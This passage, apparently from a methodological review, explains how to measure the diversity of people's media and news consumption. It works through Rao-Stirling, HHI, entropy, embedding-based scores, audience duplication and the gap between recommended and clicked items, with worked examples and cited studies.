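Researchers can choose how much distance counts in Stirling's general formula, Σ dᵢⱼ^α (pᵢ pⱼ)^β. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 ignores distance, and B scores higher. Setting both to 1 gives Rao-Stirling, and A scores higher. If β stays at 1, A overtakes B once α passes about 0.17, so B scores higher only when distance gets very little weight.

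That conclusion depends on the distances, as the electricity example shows. A reader who devotes 90% of their reading to politics and 5% each to sport and science scores 0.17. Someone who reads three subjects equally would score higher if the subjects were more than 0.25 apart. Stirling therefore presents the formula as a way to explore how the answer changes with the assumptions, and doesn't claim it is the one correct index.

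A single score also doesn't show which property produced it. If A's score fell from 0.41 to 0.30 over a year, A might have dropped science, let politics take over or moved to subjects that are closer together. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, objects that Rao-Stirling does not separate variety from balance, and proposes measuring each of the three properties on its own scale from 0 to 1 before combining them. He uses the Gini coefficient for balance and, for variety, the share of available categories in use (relative variety). The separate figures are more useful than the total for understanding why a person's reading has changed.

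### Choosing the categories

All the share-based measures depend on the list of categories, so a different list can change a reader's score substantially even when the reader opens the same articles. If the Courier files football, rugby and cricket under "sport", B's effective number falls from 3 to 1. If it splits politics into local, national and foreign, and A's seven politics articles divide three, two and two, A's inverse HHI rises from 1.85 to 4.55.

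Accounting for distance reduces this effect when the new categories are close together. Splitting politics into three kinds that are 0.1 apart raises A's Rao-Stirling score only from 0.41 to 0.45, and merging B's three games lowers B's score from 0.07 to 0. This is a good reason to prefer Rao-Stirling where believable distances exist.

Category schemes differ in how many categories they have and how many they assign to each item. *How to Diversify any Personalized Recommender?* (Slokom, Daniil and Hollink, 2024) uses a set of news articles sorted into 17 categories and a set of books sorted into 31 genres. The effective number can therefore reach 17 for news and 31 for books, so a higher raw score for books doesn't show that people read books more widely than news. Each article also has only one category, while a book can have several genres. If the researcher counts every label, someone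 who has read a single historical romance has an effective number of 2.

Changing the measure of variety can reverse the apparent trend. In *Influence of Selective Exposure to Viewing Contents Diversity*, Kakiuchi, Toriumi and colleagues (2018) studied 891 people who had joined AbemaTV on the days of two popular matches of shogi (Japanese chess). AbemaTV is a Japanese streaming service with scheduled channels and no recommender system. The researchers compared ten programmes from near the start of each person's viewing with the last ten in a five-month period. The average distance between programmes fell from 0.506 to 0.475, which suggests that viewing had narrowed. But when the researchers sorted all the programmes into 20 clusters, the entropy of the same people's viewing across the clusters rose from 0.381 to 0.436, which suggests that viewing had widened.

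Both changes were statistically significant, and they are compatible. The rise in entropy shrank as the researchers divided the programmes into more clusters, from which they infer that viewers were branching out into new broad areas while choosing more similar programmes within each. They give more weight to the broad areas and conclude that people left to choose for themselves are less likely to become fragmented or polarised. But a measure based on 20 clusters, a number they took from the service's own list of categories, is too weak to support that conclusion, because a viewer who adds cookery and football to shogi would count as more varied without encountering any new political opinions.

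Measuring variety also requires deciding what the categories should describe. *A Social Network Analysis of JWST General Observer Programs* (2026) computes the inverse HHI three times for each community of astronomers using the James Webb Space Telescope, over their fields, their countries and their institutions. A news reader's list could likewise have separate scores for topics, publishers and authors' political leanings, and these scores could move in different directions.

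Even within public service media, people disagree about which of these matters. Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, interviewed twelve people at a Dutch public broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, and asked them to pick a diverse set of five items from a list of fifteen. Their ideas of diversity varied so much that the researchers think a standard definition is unlikely. They warn that what a system measures may depend on which labels are already available. If an app tags every article by topic and none by viewpoint, topic diversity is easier to report, whether or not anyone has decided that topics are what matter.

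### Distances learned from behaviour

The distances of 0.9 and 0.1 in the example were made up, but a real study needs a source for its distances. An editor could assign them, but that becomes impractical with thousands of communities or millions of songs. Software can compare texts by the words they contain, as Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj describe. This method may place an article for a new tax close to an article against it, because the two will share much of their vocabulary.

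Another approach uses people's behavior to infer distance. In *Generalists and Specialists*, Waller and Anderson (2019) used 900 million Reddit comments from 2017. They applied word2vec, an algorithm that normally learns which words appear in similar contexts, to a record of who had commented where. It gave each of the 10,000 most active communities a vector, a list of coordinates that can be pictured as an arrow. Communities that share many commenters get arrows pointing in similar directions. Such a set of vectors is called an embedding.

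The cosine of the angle between two arrows then measures similarity: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle. One minus the cosine gives a distance. Waller and Anderson averaged the vectors of each user's communities, weighted by the number of comments, to find the user's centre. The generalist-specialist score, or GS-score, is the average cosine similarity between the user's communities and that centre, with the same weights:

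GS = Σ wⱼ cos(cⱼ, μ) ÷ Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the number of comments in community j, cⱼ is its vector and μ is the centre. A score of 1 means that the vectors of all a user's communities point the same way, so a high score means low diversity, though the paper's introduction mistakenly states the reverse. Most scores fell between 0.5 and 1. One user with a score of 0.96 commented in three communities about weddings and engagements. Another, with 0.63, took part in communities about Australia, horror, the Zelda video games and three other subjects.

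The GS-score is closely related to Rao-Stirling diversity. Waller and Anderson show that the square of the score equals the average similarity between all pairs of a user's contributions, so 1 − GS² is Rao-Stirling diversity with cosine distances, counting pairs in both orders. With the distances from the example, A's GS-score is 0.77 and B's is 0.97, almost the same as the wedding enthusiast's.

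To check that the score matched ordinary judgement, Waller and Anderson built an online quiz in which 144 people compared 1,807 pairs of users and chose the more specialised one. Agreement with the score rose towards 90% as the difference between the two users grew. But they defined a specialist in the quiz as someone whose interests "focus on a particular topic", so the results provide evidence about breadth of topics but little about viewpoints.

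Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) applied the score, previously used for commenting, to listening in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. Their embedding, built from more than 850 million playlists, places songs close together if they often appear on the same playlists. They point out that entropy gives the same result for someone who plays two Beatles songs equally often and someone who alternates between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

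Entropy and the GS-score largely agree in practice. On Reddit, differences in entropy accounted for 69% of the variation in GS-scores. On Spotify, the correlation between the GS-score and entropy across genres was −0.77, negative because a higher GS-score means less variety. Anderson and colleagues expected similar results had they used entropy. A and B are therefore an extreme pair, and a simple index will often do for broad comparisons of large groups. It is riskier for judging individuals, since some Reddit users active in more than 30 communities were more specialised than others active in five.

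Learned distances can also mislead because they reflect shared audiences rather than shared content. If politically keen people comment in both a left-wing and a right-wing community, the two may end up close together, and the consumption of someone who takes part in both will look narrow. *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* (2020) addresses part of this problem by placing communities along separate social dimensions, including age and partisanship, which a single overall distance cannot distinguish.

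Other people's habits can also change a person's score. Suppose readers of politics across the town take up sport and science, and the learned distance between A's three subjects falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A's Rao-Stirling score drops from 0.41 to 0.23 even though A reads the same things as before. Spotify retrained its embedding every day, so Anderson and colleagues used the version from a single day to keep their comparisons consistent. The distances also depend on the embedding's settings. Waller and Anderson tested their embedding with 4,392 analogies (Toronto is to the Raptors as Chicago is to which team?) and raised the share of exact answers from 30% to 72% by tuning it. Small changes in the settings could sharply reduce the embedding's quality, so two careful teams with the same data might get different distances.

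Van Dam raises a deeper objection to any measure built from pairs. His example uses industries and occupations, but a news equivalent would be three articles that each quote three people. In one version, all three quote the mayor and the other six people appear once each, so the reader hears from seven people. In another, each pair of articles shares a different person, so the reader hears from six. In both versions, any two articles quote five people between them and share one, so Rao-Stirling gives both versions the same score. Van Dam's alternative divides the effective number of people across all the articles by the average number within one. It gives 2.08 for the first version and 1.89 for the second, but it requires a record of who appears in each article, which an embedding of audience behaviour doesn't contain.

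### Comparing two distributions

Researchers often want to know how far a person's consumption departs from something else, such as what the app offered, what the person read last year or what another person reads. Jensen-Shannon divergence answers this for two sets of shares, P and Q, over the same categories. It compares each set with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = ½(P + Q)

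KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ), which measures how badly one set of shares describes another. It would be infinite if we compared P directly with Q and P included a category that Q lacks. Comparing each with their average, M, avoids that, and averaging the two divergences makes the result the same whichever of P and Q comes first. The result also equals the entropy of M minus the average entropy of P and Q.

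Suppose the app offered A 40% politics, 40% sport and 20% science. Averaging these with A's shares gives 55%, 30% and 15%, which have an entropy of 0.975 nats. The average entropy of the two original sets is 0.928, and the divergence is the difference, about 0.05. Many researchers divide this by its maximum, ln 2 (0.69), to get a scale from 0 to 1. A scores 0.07 on that scale. Some software reports the square root of that score instead, 0.26.

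A person can have a low divergence without consuming varied content. Someone who reads only politics on an app that offers only politics scores 0, because the topic shares in what they read match those in what the app offers. The meaning of the score therefore depends on the comparison. Some normative diversity metrics use this kind of divergence to compare recommendations with a standard drawn from a theory of democracy.

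The divergence also ignores disparity, so the choice of categories causes the same problem as before. A's politics, sport and science share no label with B's football, rugby and cricket, so the two readers score the maximum of 1 even though both read about sport. Filing B's three games under "sport" lowers the score to 0.61.

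## Measuring how varied a whole audience's consumption is

A company can't determine how varied its whole audience's consumption is from individual users' diversity scores alone, because those scores don't show whether users consume the same things as each other.

Suppose three populations of 100 people can choose between two genres, X and Y, and each person watches ten programmes. In the mixed population, everyone watches five programmes from each genre. In the split population, 50 people watch only X and 50 watch only Y. In the uniform population, everyone watches only X.

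The mixed and split populations both have 500 viewings of X and 500 of Y, so a broadcaster with only ratings could not tell them apart, even though everyone in the mixed population watches both genres and nobody in the split population does. Individual diversity scores could not distinguish the split population from the uniform one, because everyone in both has the lowest possible score and only the totals differ.

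### Within people and between people

Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024), in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, measure the two aspects separately. They place each genre on a number line and calculate the mean and variance of what each user consumes. The average of the individual variances is within-person diversity, which they call intra-user diversity. The variance of the individual means is between-person diversity, or inter-user diversity. If everyone consumes the same number of items, the two add up to the variance of all consumption pooled together:

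total variance = average individual variance + variance of individual means

Entropy divides in the same way, and it doesn't require genres to lie on a line:

total entropy = average individual entropy + mutual information between person and category

Mutual information measures how much knowing who consumed an item tells you about its category. In the split population, a viewer's name is enough to tell you the genre, while in the mixed population it tells you nothing. With X at 0 and Y at 1 on the number line, and entropy in nats, the results are:

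| Population | Total variance | Within | Between | Total entropy | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Split | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Effective numbers multiply instead of adding, so the mixed population, with two genres per person and one distinct diet, has a total of two genres, as does the split population, with one genre per person and two distinct diets. For an audience of two people who consume equal amounts, the mutual information is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their diets.

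Variance accounts for how far apart genres are, but it reduces each person's diet to an average. Suppose half a town reads only centrist papers and the other half divides its reading equally between the far left and the far right. Both halves average at the centre, so the between-person variance is zero, although the two halves have no paper in common. The mutual information is 0.69, as in the split population.

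Anwar and colleagues combine their two parts into a single "filter bubble effect" score, between-person diversity divided by within-person diversity. The mixed population scores 0 and the split population scores infinity, which seems right. In the uniform population the ratio is zero divided by zero, so a few stray choices could produce almost any value. They also define homogeneity as 1 ÷ √(between² + within²), which is 4 for both the mixed and the split populations. They preferred this formula to the inverse of the standard deviation of all consumption because the inverse does not explicitly contain the two parts. But the variance of all consumption is already the sum of the two parts, so reporting them separately is simpler and loses less information.

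According to Anwar and colleagues, two earlier studies of recommenders used "filter bubble" to mean only that individuals' consumption is narrow. By that definition, the uniform population is in a filter bubble as much as the split one is, even though everyone in the uniform population watches the same genre.

Short records also distort the division. If a researcher sees only one programme per person, each person's measured diversity is zero and all the variety appears to lie between people, so the mixed population looks the same as the split one. Comparisons between groups therefore need records of similar length, preferably long ones.

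*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post*, some of whom saw AI-written answers above the paper's ordinary search results. Counting both the answers displayed and the articles opened, the effective number of topics per reader was 4.58 without the answers and 5.55 with them. For each group as a whole, it was 44.4 without the answers and 46.4 with them. Readers who saw the answers also had more topics in common with one another, because each reader's range grew proportionally more than the whole group's did. Dividing the group figure by the individual one gives about 9.7 distinct diets without the answers and 8.4 with them. These are rough estimates, because the published averages aren't quite the ones the decomposition requires.

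### Concentration and coverage

Aggregate concentration is how far an audience's total consumption falls on a few items or sources. The HHI and the Gini coefficient measure it as they do for one person, but with shares of the whole audience's consumption. Catalogue coverage is the proportion of available items that reach at least one person.

Suppose eight of the Courier's nine small rivals in the invented town close and their 80 readers move to the ninth. The measures respond very differently, and two of them depend on whether the researcher keeps the closed outlets on the list:

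| Measure | Before | After, counting two outlets | After, counting all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHI | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The Gini coefficient halves when the list includes only the surviving outlets, as if the closures had made the town's reading more equal. The HHI barely changes, because an outlet without readers adds nothing to the sum of squares. That makes the HHI better for detecting dominance and for comparing markets of different sizes. The Gini coefficient and coverage are better for measuring how much of a fixed catalogue goes unused. Coverage doesn't measure dominance, since it counts an outlet with ten readers the same as one with 910.

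Matter and Widmer (2026), in *Who Owns the Online Media?*, calculated the HHI for news websites in ten countries, using unique visitors from 2018 to 2020. In most countries it was between 0.02 and 0.14. It was 0.20 in Britain, equivalent to five sites of equal size, and 0.26 in Poland, equivalent to just under four. Grouping the sites by their ultimate owners, the people or bodies at the end of each ownership chain, lowered Poland's figure to 0.16. The HHI therefore depends on whether sites or owners are counted, much as a measure of one person's diversity depends on the choice of categories.

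Visitor totals can also hide how much people depend on an outlet. Suppose 500 people read only the Courier, and another 500 read the Herald and four other papers. The Courier and the Herald have equal reach, but if people divide their attention equally among the papers they read, the Courier has 50% of the town's attention and the Herald has 10%. The economist Andrea Prat proposed measuring media power by such attention shares. Matter and Widmer found that shares based on web traffic correlated strongly with attention shares, so traffic shares may be adequate for comparing markets, though they are less reliable for judging one outlet with unusually loyal readers.

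### Overlap between people

Jaccard similarity compares two people by dividing the number of items they both consumed by the number that at least one of them consumed. Two readers who each open ten articles, five of them the same, have a similarity of 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. Averaging over all pairs gives a figure for the whole audience.

A high average similarity indicates that people consume the same things, but a low average doesn't show that an audience has split into separate groups. Suppose there are two programmes in genre X and two in genre Y, and everyone watches two of the four. In a large split population, half the people watch both X programmes and half watch both Y programmes, so a random pair shares either everything or nothing and the average similarity is 0.50. In a mixed population, everyone picks one programme from each genre at random, and the average is lower, at 0.42, even though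 there are no separate groups.

This happens because the average number of items two people share depends almost entirely on each item's total audience. In a large audience where everyone's list is the same length, that average equals the square of the length times the HHI over items. In both populations here, it is 4 × 0.25, or one programme. To find camps, a researcher has to examine how similarity varies between pairs, or compare pairs within a suspected group with pairs that cross its boundary.

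Overlap can still be low when concentration, as measured by the Gini coefficient, is high. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, used language models to simulate shoppers and measured the lists of products shown to them. After 15 rounds with a catalogue of toys, a recommender called TIGER had the lowest average similarity between shoppers' lists of the four systems tested, 0.014, but the highest Gini coefficient, 0.970. With lists of five toys, a similarity that low means that most pairs of shoppers had no toy in common. TIGER probably ignored most of the catalogue but spread its recommendations fairly widely over the rest. Someone who saw only the Gini coefficient could easily have concluded that everyone was getting the same few toys.

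### Audience duplication between outlets

Researchers often know which outlets share users, even when they don't have each person's full record. They can then use audience duplication, the proportion of people who use both of two outlets, to correct misleading impressions from audience totals. Fletcher and Nielsen point out in *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?* that a brand that reaches 5% of news users is not evidence of fragmentation if many of its users also use a brand that reaches 50%.

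Some duplication happens by chance, so researchers need a null model, an estimate of how much to expect if people chose each outlet independently. If one outlet reaches 30% of people and another 20%, the expected duplication is 30% × 20%, or 6%. Webster and Ksiazek (2012) drew a link between two outlets whenever the observed duplication exceeded the expected amount. Their American data from March 2009 covered 98 television channels and 138 internet brands, each with a reach of at least 3%. The outlets differed greatly in popularity, but almost every one was linked to almost all the others. Webster and Ksiazek concluded that audiences were much less fragmented than one might expect from the long list of small outlets, and Webster later wrote of a "massively overlapping culture".

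The study found a network centralisation of 0.86%, so outlets had almost equal numbers of links. Centralisation would also be low if there were no links, so the evidence against fragmentation is the network's density, the proportion of possible links that exist.

Two sites are linked when their audiences overlap more than chance predicts, whether the excess is small or very large. Mukerjee, Majó-Vázquez and González-Bailón objected to this in *Networks of Audience Overlap in the Consumption of Digital News* and added a test of statistical significance. They applied it to 133 British news sites around the 2016 Brexit referendum and 332 American sites around that year's presidential election. The test removed 12% of the British links and 14% of the American ones, leaving most sites linked to most others. But when the researchers removed the links with the weakest overlap, only 21 British and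 48 American sites remained connected in the main network. They described a small core of popular sites with a looser periphery.

Webster and his colleague Harsh Taneja defended the original approach. In *Response to Webster and Taneja's Response* (2018), Mukerjee and colleagues compared yes-or-no links to a map on which roads between small towns look the same as highways between cities. They said they wanted to qualify the idea of massive overlap, which they thought applied only to the core. The two sides were partly measuring different things. Large sites can share more users simply because they have more, and the five most central British sites in the weighted network were also the five with the greatest reach. The core is therefore good evidence that large sites dominate, but it doesn't show that users of small sites are isolated.

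In both approaches, the null model ignores differences in how much media people use. Suppose half the population has a 40% chance of using any given outlet, the other half has a 10% chance, and nobody prefers one outlet to another. Every outlet reaches 25% of people, so the expected duplication is 6.25%, but the actual figure is 8.5%. With enough data, every pair of outlets would be linked, only because heavy users are more likely to use any outlet. Tracking data can make this worse by counting very brief use. Fletcher and Nielsen note that it can count someone as a channel's viewer after one minute of viewing in a month.

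The null model also fails for outlets that everyone uses. If outlets X and Y both reach 100% of people, the expected duplication is 100%, and the observed duplication cannot exceed it. The method therefore finds no link between the two genres in the mixed population, where everyone consumes both. It also finds none in the split and uniform populations, so it cannot distinguish the three.

This may have affected Fletcher and Nielsen's comparison of six countries. They surveyed people about the 14 most popular news outlets in each country and linked two outlets only if their audiences overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. Spain had 93% of the possible links, the United States 87% and Britain only 44%. Fletcher and Nielsen suggest that British audiences overlapped less because the BBC dominated, reaching 78% of respondents, many of whom had used no other source that week. But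 another outlet can only be linked to the BBC if significantly more than 78% of its users also use the BBC, so some of Britain's links could be missing because so many people used the BBC. The BBC belongs to only 13 of the 91 possible pairs, so this could explain at most about a quarter of the missing links.

Even an accurate measure of duplication shows only that people used the same outlets. *Network Analysis in Communication Research*, a 2026 review, notes that audience networks do not reveal what people chose within those outlets. Two people who visit the BBC's site every day count as overlapping even if one reads only politics and the other only football.

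### The variety of people who consume one item

All these measures use a table in which each row shows one person's diet and each column shows one item's audience. Mutual information is the same in both directions. In the split population, knowing the viewer halves the possible genres from two to one, and knowing the genre halves the possible viewers from 100 to 50.

Researchers usually want to know what kinds of people an item attracts, so they first group people, for example by political affiliation. The variety of an audience is therefore separate from the variety of what each member consumes. If the 50 people who watch X are half Democrats and half Republicans, X has a politically mixed audience even if none of them watches anything else.

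Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, tested whether a mixed audience is a sign of a reliable news site. They used the browsing records of 6,890 Americans who had placed themselves on a scale from 1 (strong Democrat) to 7 (strong Republican). For each site, they calculated the variance of its visitors' positions. A site with equal numbers of 1s and 7s has a variance of 9, while one with equal numbers of 3s and 5s has a variance of 1, although the two audiences have the same entropy. A site that attracts only independents scores 0, as does one that attracts only strong Republicans.

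They compared the variances with scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate sites on criteria such as accountability and financial transparency. A site's number of visitors was almost unrelated to its score (a correlation of 0.03). The political variance of its audience was more strongly related, with a correlation of 0.38 after adjusting for the audience's average politics. That adjustment matters because an audience whose average is close to either end of the scale cannot vary much. Weighting visitors by how many pages they viewed reduced the correlation to 0.22.

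These correlations are too weak for judging a single site, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores. The relationship was much stronger among sites with mostly Republican audiences than among those with mostly Democratic ones, where it was weak, and statistically indistinguishable from zero when visitors were weighted by page views. Bhadani and colleagues propose audience diversity as one signal among several for ranking news. In their tests, adding it to a simple recommender raised the average reliability of the top-ranked sites. They acknowledge that someone could use automated accounts to fake a mixed audience. Because the ratings apply to whole sites, the study doesn't show which articles on a site are reliable.

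### Which measure for which worry

People who worry about an audience's consumption may have isolation, sameness or dominance in mind, and a measure that detects one can miss another:

| Worry | Example | Measures that detect it | Measures that can miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation: groups of people have little in common | The split population | High between-person diversity; pairs of people who share nothing; items with one-sided audiences | Audience totals; average Jaccard similarity |
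| Sameness: everyone consumes much the same things | The mixed and uniform populations | Low between-person diversity; high average Jaccard similarity | Individual diversity scores; duplication compared with chance |
| Dominance: a few items or sources take most consumption | The uniform population; the Courier's town | HHI; the largest source's share of readers or attention | Coverage; the number of links between outlets |

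The size of each component matters as well as its proportion of the total. Nobody in the Courier's town reads more than one outlet, so all the variety in its reading lies between people, as in the split population. But the total entropy is only 0.50 nats, equivalent to 1.65 equally popular outlets, because 910 of the town's 1,000 adults read the same newspaper. A regulator who looked only at the proportion would wrongly conclude that the town suffers from isolation.

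## What was available, shown, opened and read

Every measure described so far starts with a list of items, but there are several possible lists for each reader. Suppose the Courier's app has 500 articles one morning and its recommender picks ten for a particular reader. She scrolls past six of them, opens two and finishes one. The app also sends her an alert about an article outside those ten, which she also opens. Her diversity score depends on whether the researcher uses the 500 articles, the ten, the six, the three she opened or the one she finished.

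### What each record leaves out

Availability is the easiest of these for outsiders to record, because anyone can usually browse a catalogue. Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj describe an Australian project that searched Netflix, Stan and Amazon Prime Video for local titles, using the services' own categories and words such as "Australian". The resulting database measures the diversity of what was supplied, not what people watched.

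Logged exposure is the list of ten articles. It includes four that never appeared on the reader's screen and omits the one in the alert. Some companies also log impressions, which record that an item appeared on the screen. Impressions are closer to what the reader saw, though she may have been looking away from the screen.

An opening, usually a click or a tap, is the first record of something the reader did, and most figures for consumption diversity are based on openings. Counting openings gives an article she closed after two seconds the same weight as one she finished. It also leaves out what she learned from headlines she didn't tap, which may be most of what she knows about some subjects.

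Researchers who want to measure reading generally use time on the page or how far someone scrolled. Both are imperfect. For example, time on the page keeps increasing when someone leaves an article open on their phone and walks away. The choice of layer can change a study's conclusion as well as its precision, as it did when Barrie and colleagues compared attention with likes and shares.

People reach articles by routes that the recommendation log doesn't cover, such as the alert, and in a real app those routes can account for most of what they open. Each layer is therefore not always a subset of the one before, and a researcher can't assume that variety shrinks at every step from the 500 articles to the one.

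### One news app, layer by layer

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compares the layers inside a working news app, using records from January to June 2026. The records cover 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. The recommended items come from 4,613 lists, each prepared for one user on one day and averaging about 21 articles.

Recommendations were spread much more evenly across news categories and publishers than clicks were. With all users pooled, normalised entropy across categories was 0.84 for recommendations and 0.54 for clicks. Across publishers, it was 0.91 for recommendations and 0.63 for clicks. The largest category accounted for 37% of recommendations and 69% of clicks.

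The obvious interpretation is that the app offered people a varied selection and they chose a narrow part of it. The trouble is that few of the clicks had anything to do with the lists. For 11,440 clicks, Park had a list logged for the same user on the same day, and only 11.29% of the clicked articles were on it. Most clicks came from elsewhere in the app:

| Where the click came from | Share of clicks | Clicked article was on that day's list |
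|---|---|---|
| Headline modules | 65.4% | 10.05% |
| Category tabs | 14.0% | 17.93% |
| Home page or feed | 9.3% | 12.19% |
| Newsroom pages | 7.0% | 9.05% |
| Links from other articles | 4.1% | 8.10% |

Park had no complete record of what the headline modules displayed. If editors had filled them with politics, a reader who tapped headlines at random would have a click history full of politics. The gap between 0.84 and 0.54 could come from readers' choices, editors' choices or both, and these logs are not enough to separate the two influences.

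The figure of 11.29% also needs a baseline, because a clicked article may be on someone's list by chance. Park calculated that this would happen 9.13% of the time if each list were a random draw, of the same length, from everything the app recommended to anyone that day. Lists of the articles most often recommended to other users would have done slightly better, at 9.52%. The personalised lists therefore contained some information about what people would open, but they beat these unpersonalised lists by less than two percentage points. The first five places did better relative to chance, matching 4.99% of clicks against an expected 3.41%. Even a match doesn't show that the recommendation led to the click, since it's impossible to tell from the logs which came first that day.

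Users had also told the app which categories interested them, and a company might mistake these stated interests for consumption. Among 698 users with both a profile and clicks, 77% had listed the category they clicked most, but shuffling the lists among users still produced a match 62% of the time. The lists also missed much of what else users clicked. Their overlap with each user's three most-clicked categories was low, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.23.

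### Why a short record looks narrow

Comparing long lists of recommendations with short lists of clicks creates a second problem, which would exist even if every click came from a recommendation.

Suppose the Courier's app shows a reader 100 articles over a month, 25 in each of four categories, so the HHI of the list is 0.25. She opens five of them without regard to category. Five articles can't divide equally among four categories, and chance usually makes the division more uneven than it has to be, so the HHI of her clicks averages 0.39. Her clicks are more concentrated than the list, which makes her tastes appear narrow although she has no preference among the categories.

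The bias grows as the record gets shorter. If someone picks n articles independently from a source with a true HHI of H, the expected HHI of the picks is H + (1 − H) ÷ n. With one click, the HHI is always 1 and the entropy is always 0, whatever the person's tastes.

Count matching removes this bias by shortening the longer record. The researcher draws five of the 100 listed articles at random, calculates their HHI, repeats this many times and takes the average. In the example the average is also 0.39, so the gap disappears. If the reader had opened five articles about politics, her HHI would have been 1, and the remaining gap of 0.61 would have reflected a real difference in variety.

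Park used 300 random draws for each user. Before matching, the average user's clicks had an entropy 0.288 lower than the user's recommendations. After matching, the gap was 0.032 among the 284 users with at least five clicks and 0.010 among those with at least ten. Part of this fall comes from leaving out the people with the fewest clicks, whose entropy was almost bound to be low. Short records can't explain the pooled gap, from 0.84 to 0.54, because it is based on more than 17,000 clicks, although people who click a lot have more influence on it.

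Clicks differed from recommendations more clearly in concentration than in entropy. Park also examined 251 users with fuller records, who had at least 20 recommended articles, clicks on at least two days and two stated interests. Their clicks had an HHI 0.082 higher than matched samples of their recommendations, roughly the difference between using four categories equally and using three. The same users had an entropy gap of only 0.025, so the change of group doesn't explain the contrast between the two measures.

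This is probably because Park normalised entropy by the number of categories that appear in each sample, the version that measures only balance. Suppose four matched recommendations cover four categories, and the reader opens two articles about politics and two about sport. Both samples have a normalised entropy of 1, but their HHIs are 0.25 and 0.50 because the HHI also depends on the number of categories. Park's users seem to have spread their clicks about as evenly as a random sample of their recommendations would have, but over fewer categories.

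Some of the HHI gap that remains after matching the counts could reflect differences in timing. A person's clicks may all come from the week of an election, when one subject dominates the news, while the matched recommendations can come from any logged day in six months.

Park's other main result, a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.471 between clicks and matched recommendations, is harder to interpret. Shortening both records makes them differ more by chance. Two random samples of five articles each, drawn from the same ten equally common categories, have an average divergence of about 0.6 on the same scale. Longer samples would differ less, so 0.471 can't be called high without a comparison to the divergence expected by chance.

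The study covers one unnamed app, and Park warns that these gaps may differ in size on other apps. It measured categories and publishers, not viewpoints, so it provides no evidence about political balance. Outsiders cannot check the raw data because only authorised staff had access and the company cannot safely release people's reading histories. Other researchers can reuse the method of keeping the layers separate, for which Park has published code.

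### Six sources of data

Park's data came from inside a company. Most researchers have to work with something else, and each source has its own blind spots:

| Source | What it records | Main errors | Who can obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | What people remember using | Poor memory, flattering answers | Anyone who can pay for a sample |
| Audience meter | Programmes playing near panel members | Few viewers for small channels, little public detail | Mostly paying customers |
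| Browser tracking | Pages opened, sometimes what they displayed | Unusual volunteers, missing apps and devices | Researchers who recruit or buy a panel |
| Platform log | Items shown and opened on one service | Nothing about other services | The company, and anyone it or the law lets in |
| Data donation | The history a service lets its users download | Unusual volunteers, often no record of items shown but not opened | Researchers who recruit donors |
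| Outside audit | What a service shows to test accounts | Test accounts do not behave like real people | Anyone with the skill, subject to law and the service's terms |

Surveys are the only practical way to cover a whole media diet, including car radio and borrowed newspapers, and Ofcom relies on them to assess media plurality. Their best-known weakness is that people overstate how much news they follow. In 2009 the political scientist Markus Prior compared American surveys with Nielsen's ratings and found that the surveys overestimated the audience for network television news by a factor of three on average.

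Over-reporting can bias a diversity score in either direction. Someone who watched one channel but names three will make their diet look more varied than it is, while a Republican who mostly watches the local station but names Fox News out of loyalty will make theirs look more partisan.

The second kind of error may explain a disagreement that Prior (2013) examined in *Media and Political Polarization*. Surveys of American cable news viewers usually found that people favoured channels on their own side. The economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found much weaker signs of this in tracking data on web browsing. Cable viewers may really favour their own side more than web users do, or the surveys may have been wrong about what people watched. Finding out would require tracking television viewing too.

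Nielsen measured television viewing in a random sample of about 10,000 households, but its detailed estimates were not public. The ratings that were easy to obtain gave average audiences. Fox News, for example, had about two million viewers in prime time, or 0.7% of the population. This average doesn't show whether the same people watched each night. If two million different people watched each night for a week, the channel would reach 14 million. Another project used mobile phones that picked up the sound of nearby televisions and radios and matched it to a database of programmes. It produced records for individuals, which a study of diversity needs, but only in New York and Chicago.

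Browser tracking records each person's web visits, and researchers can also survey the same people, as Gentzkow and Shapiro did to learn participants' ideology. A page's address shows what someone opened but not which other headlines were on the screen. Software that saves a copy of each page can capture those headlines too, if enough people agree to install it. Those who agree may well be less concerned about privacy, or more interested in research, than everyone else.

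A platform's own log is the best source for comparing what people saw with what they opened, but it is a poor guide to their whole media diet, because someone who reads politics in one app and sport in another looks like a specialist in both logs. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep the data to themselves. Ranaivoson and Domazetovikj cite Netflix, which has very detailed viewing records but publishes only selected parts of them.

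Data donation lets researchers get data from a company's users instead of from the company. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and they can pass it on to a researcher. In an outside audit, the researcher sets up test accounts instead of using real users, has one account open left-wing articles and another right-wing ones, and compares what the service shows them next. This gives the researcher unusually good control over the causes of exposure, but it doesn't show what people would have opened.

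### Who can see platform data in 2026

Researchers once got much of their social media data through tools that companies offered voluntarily. Twitter, now X, withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to access (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

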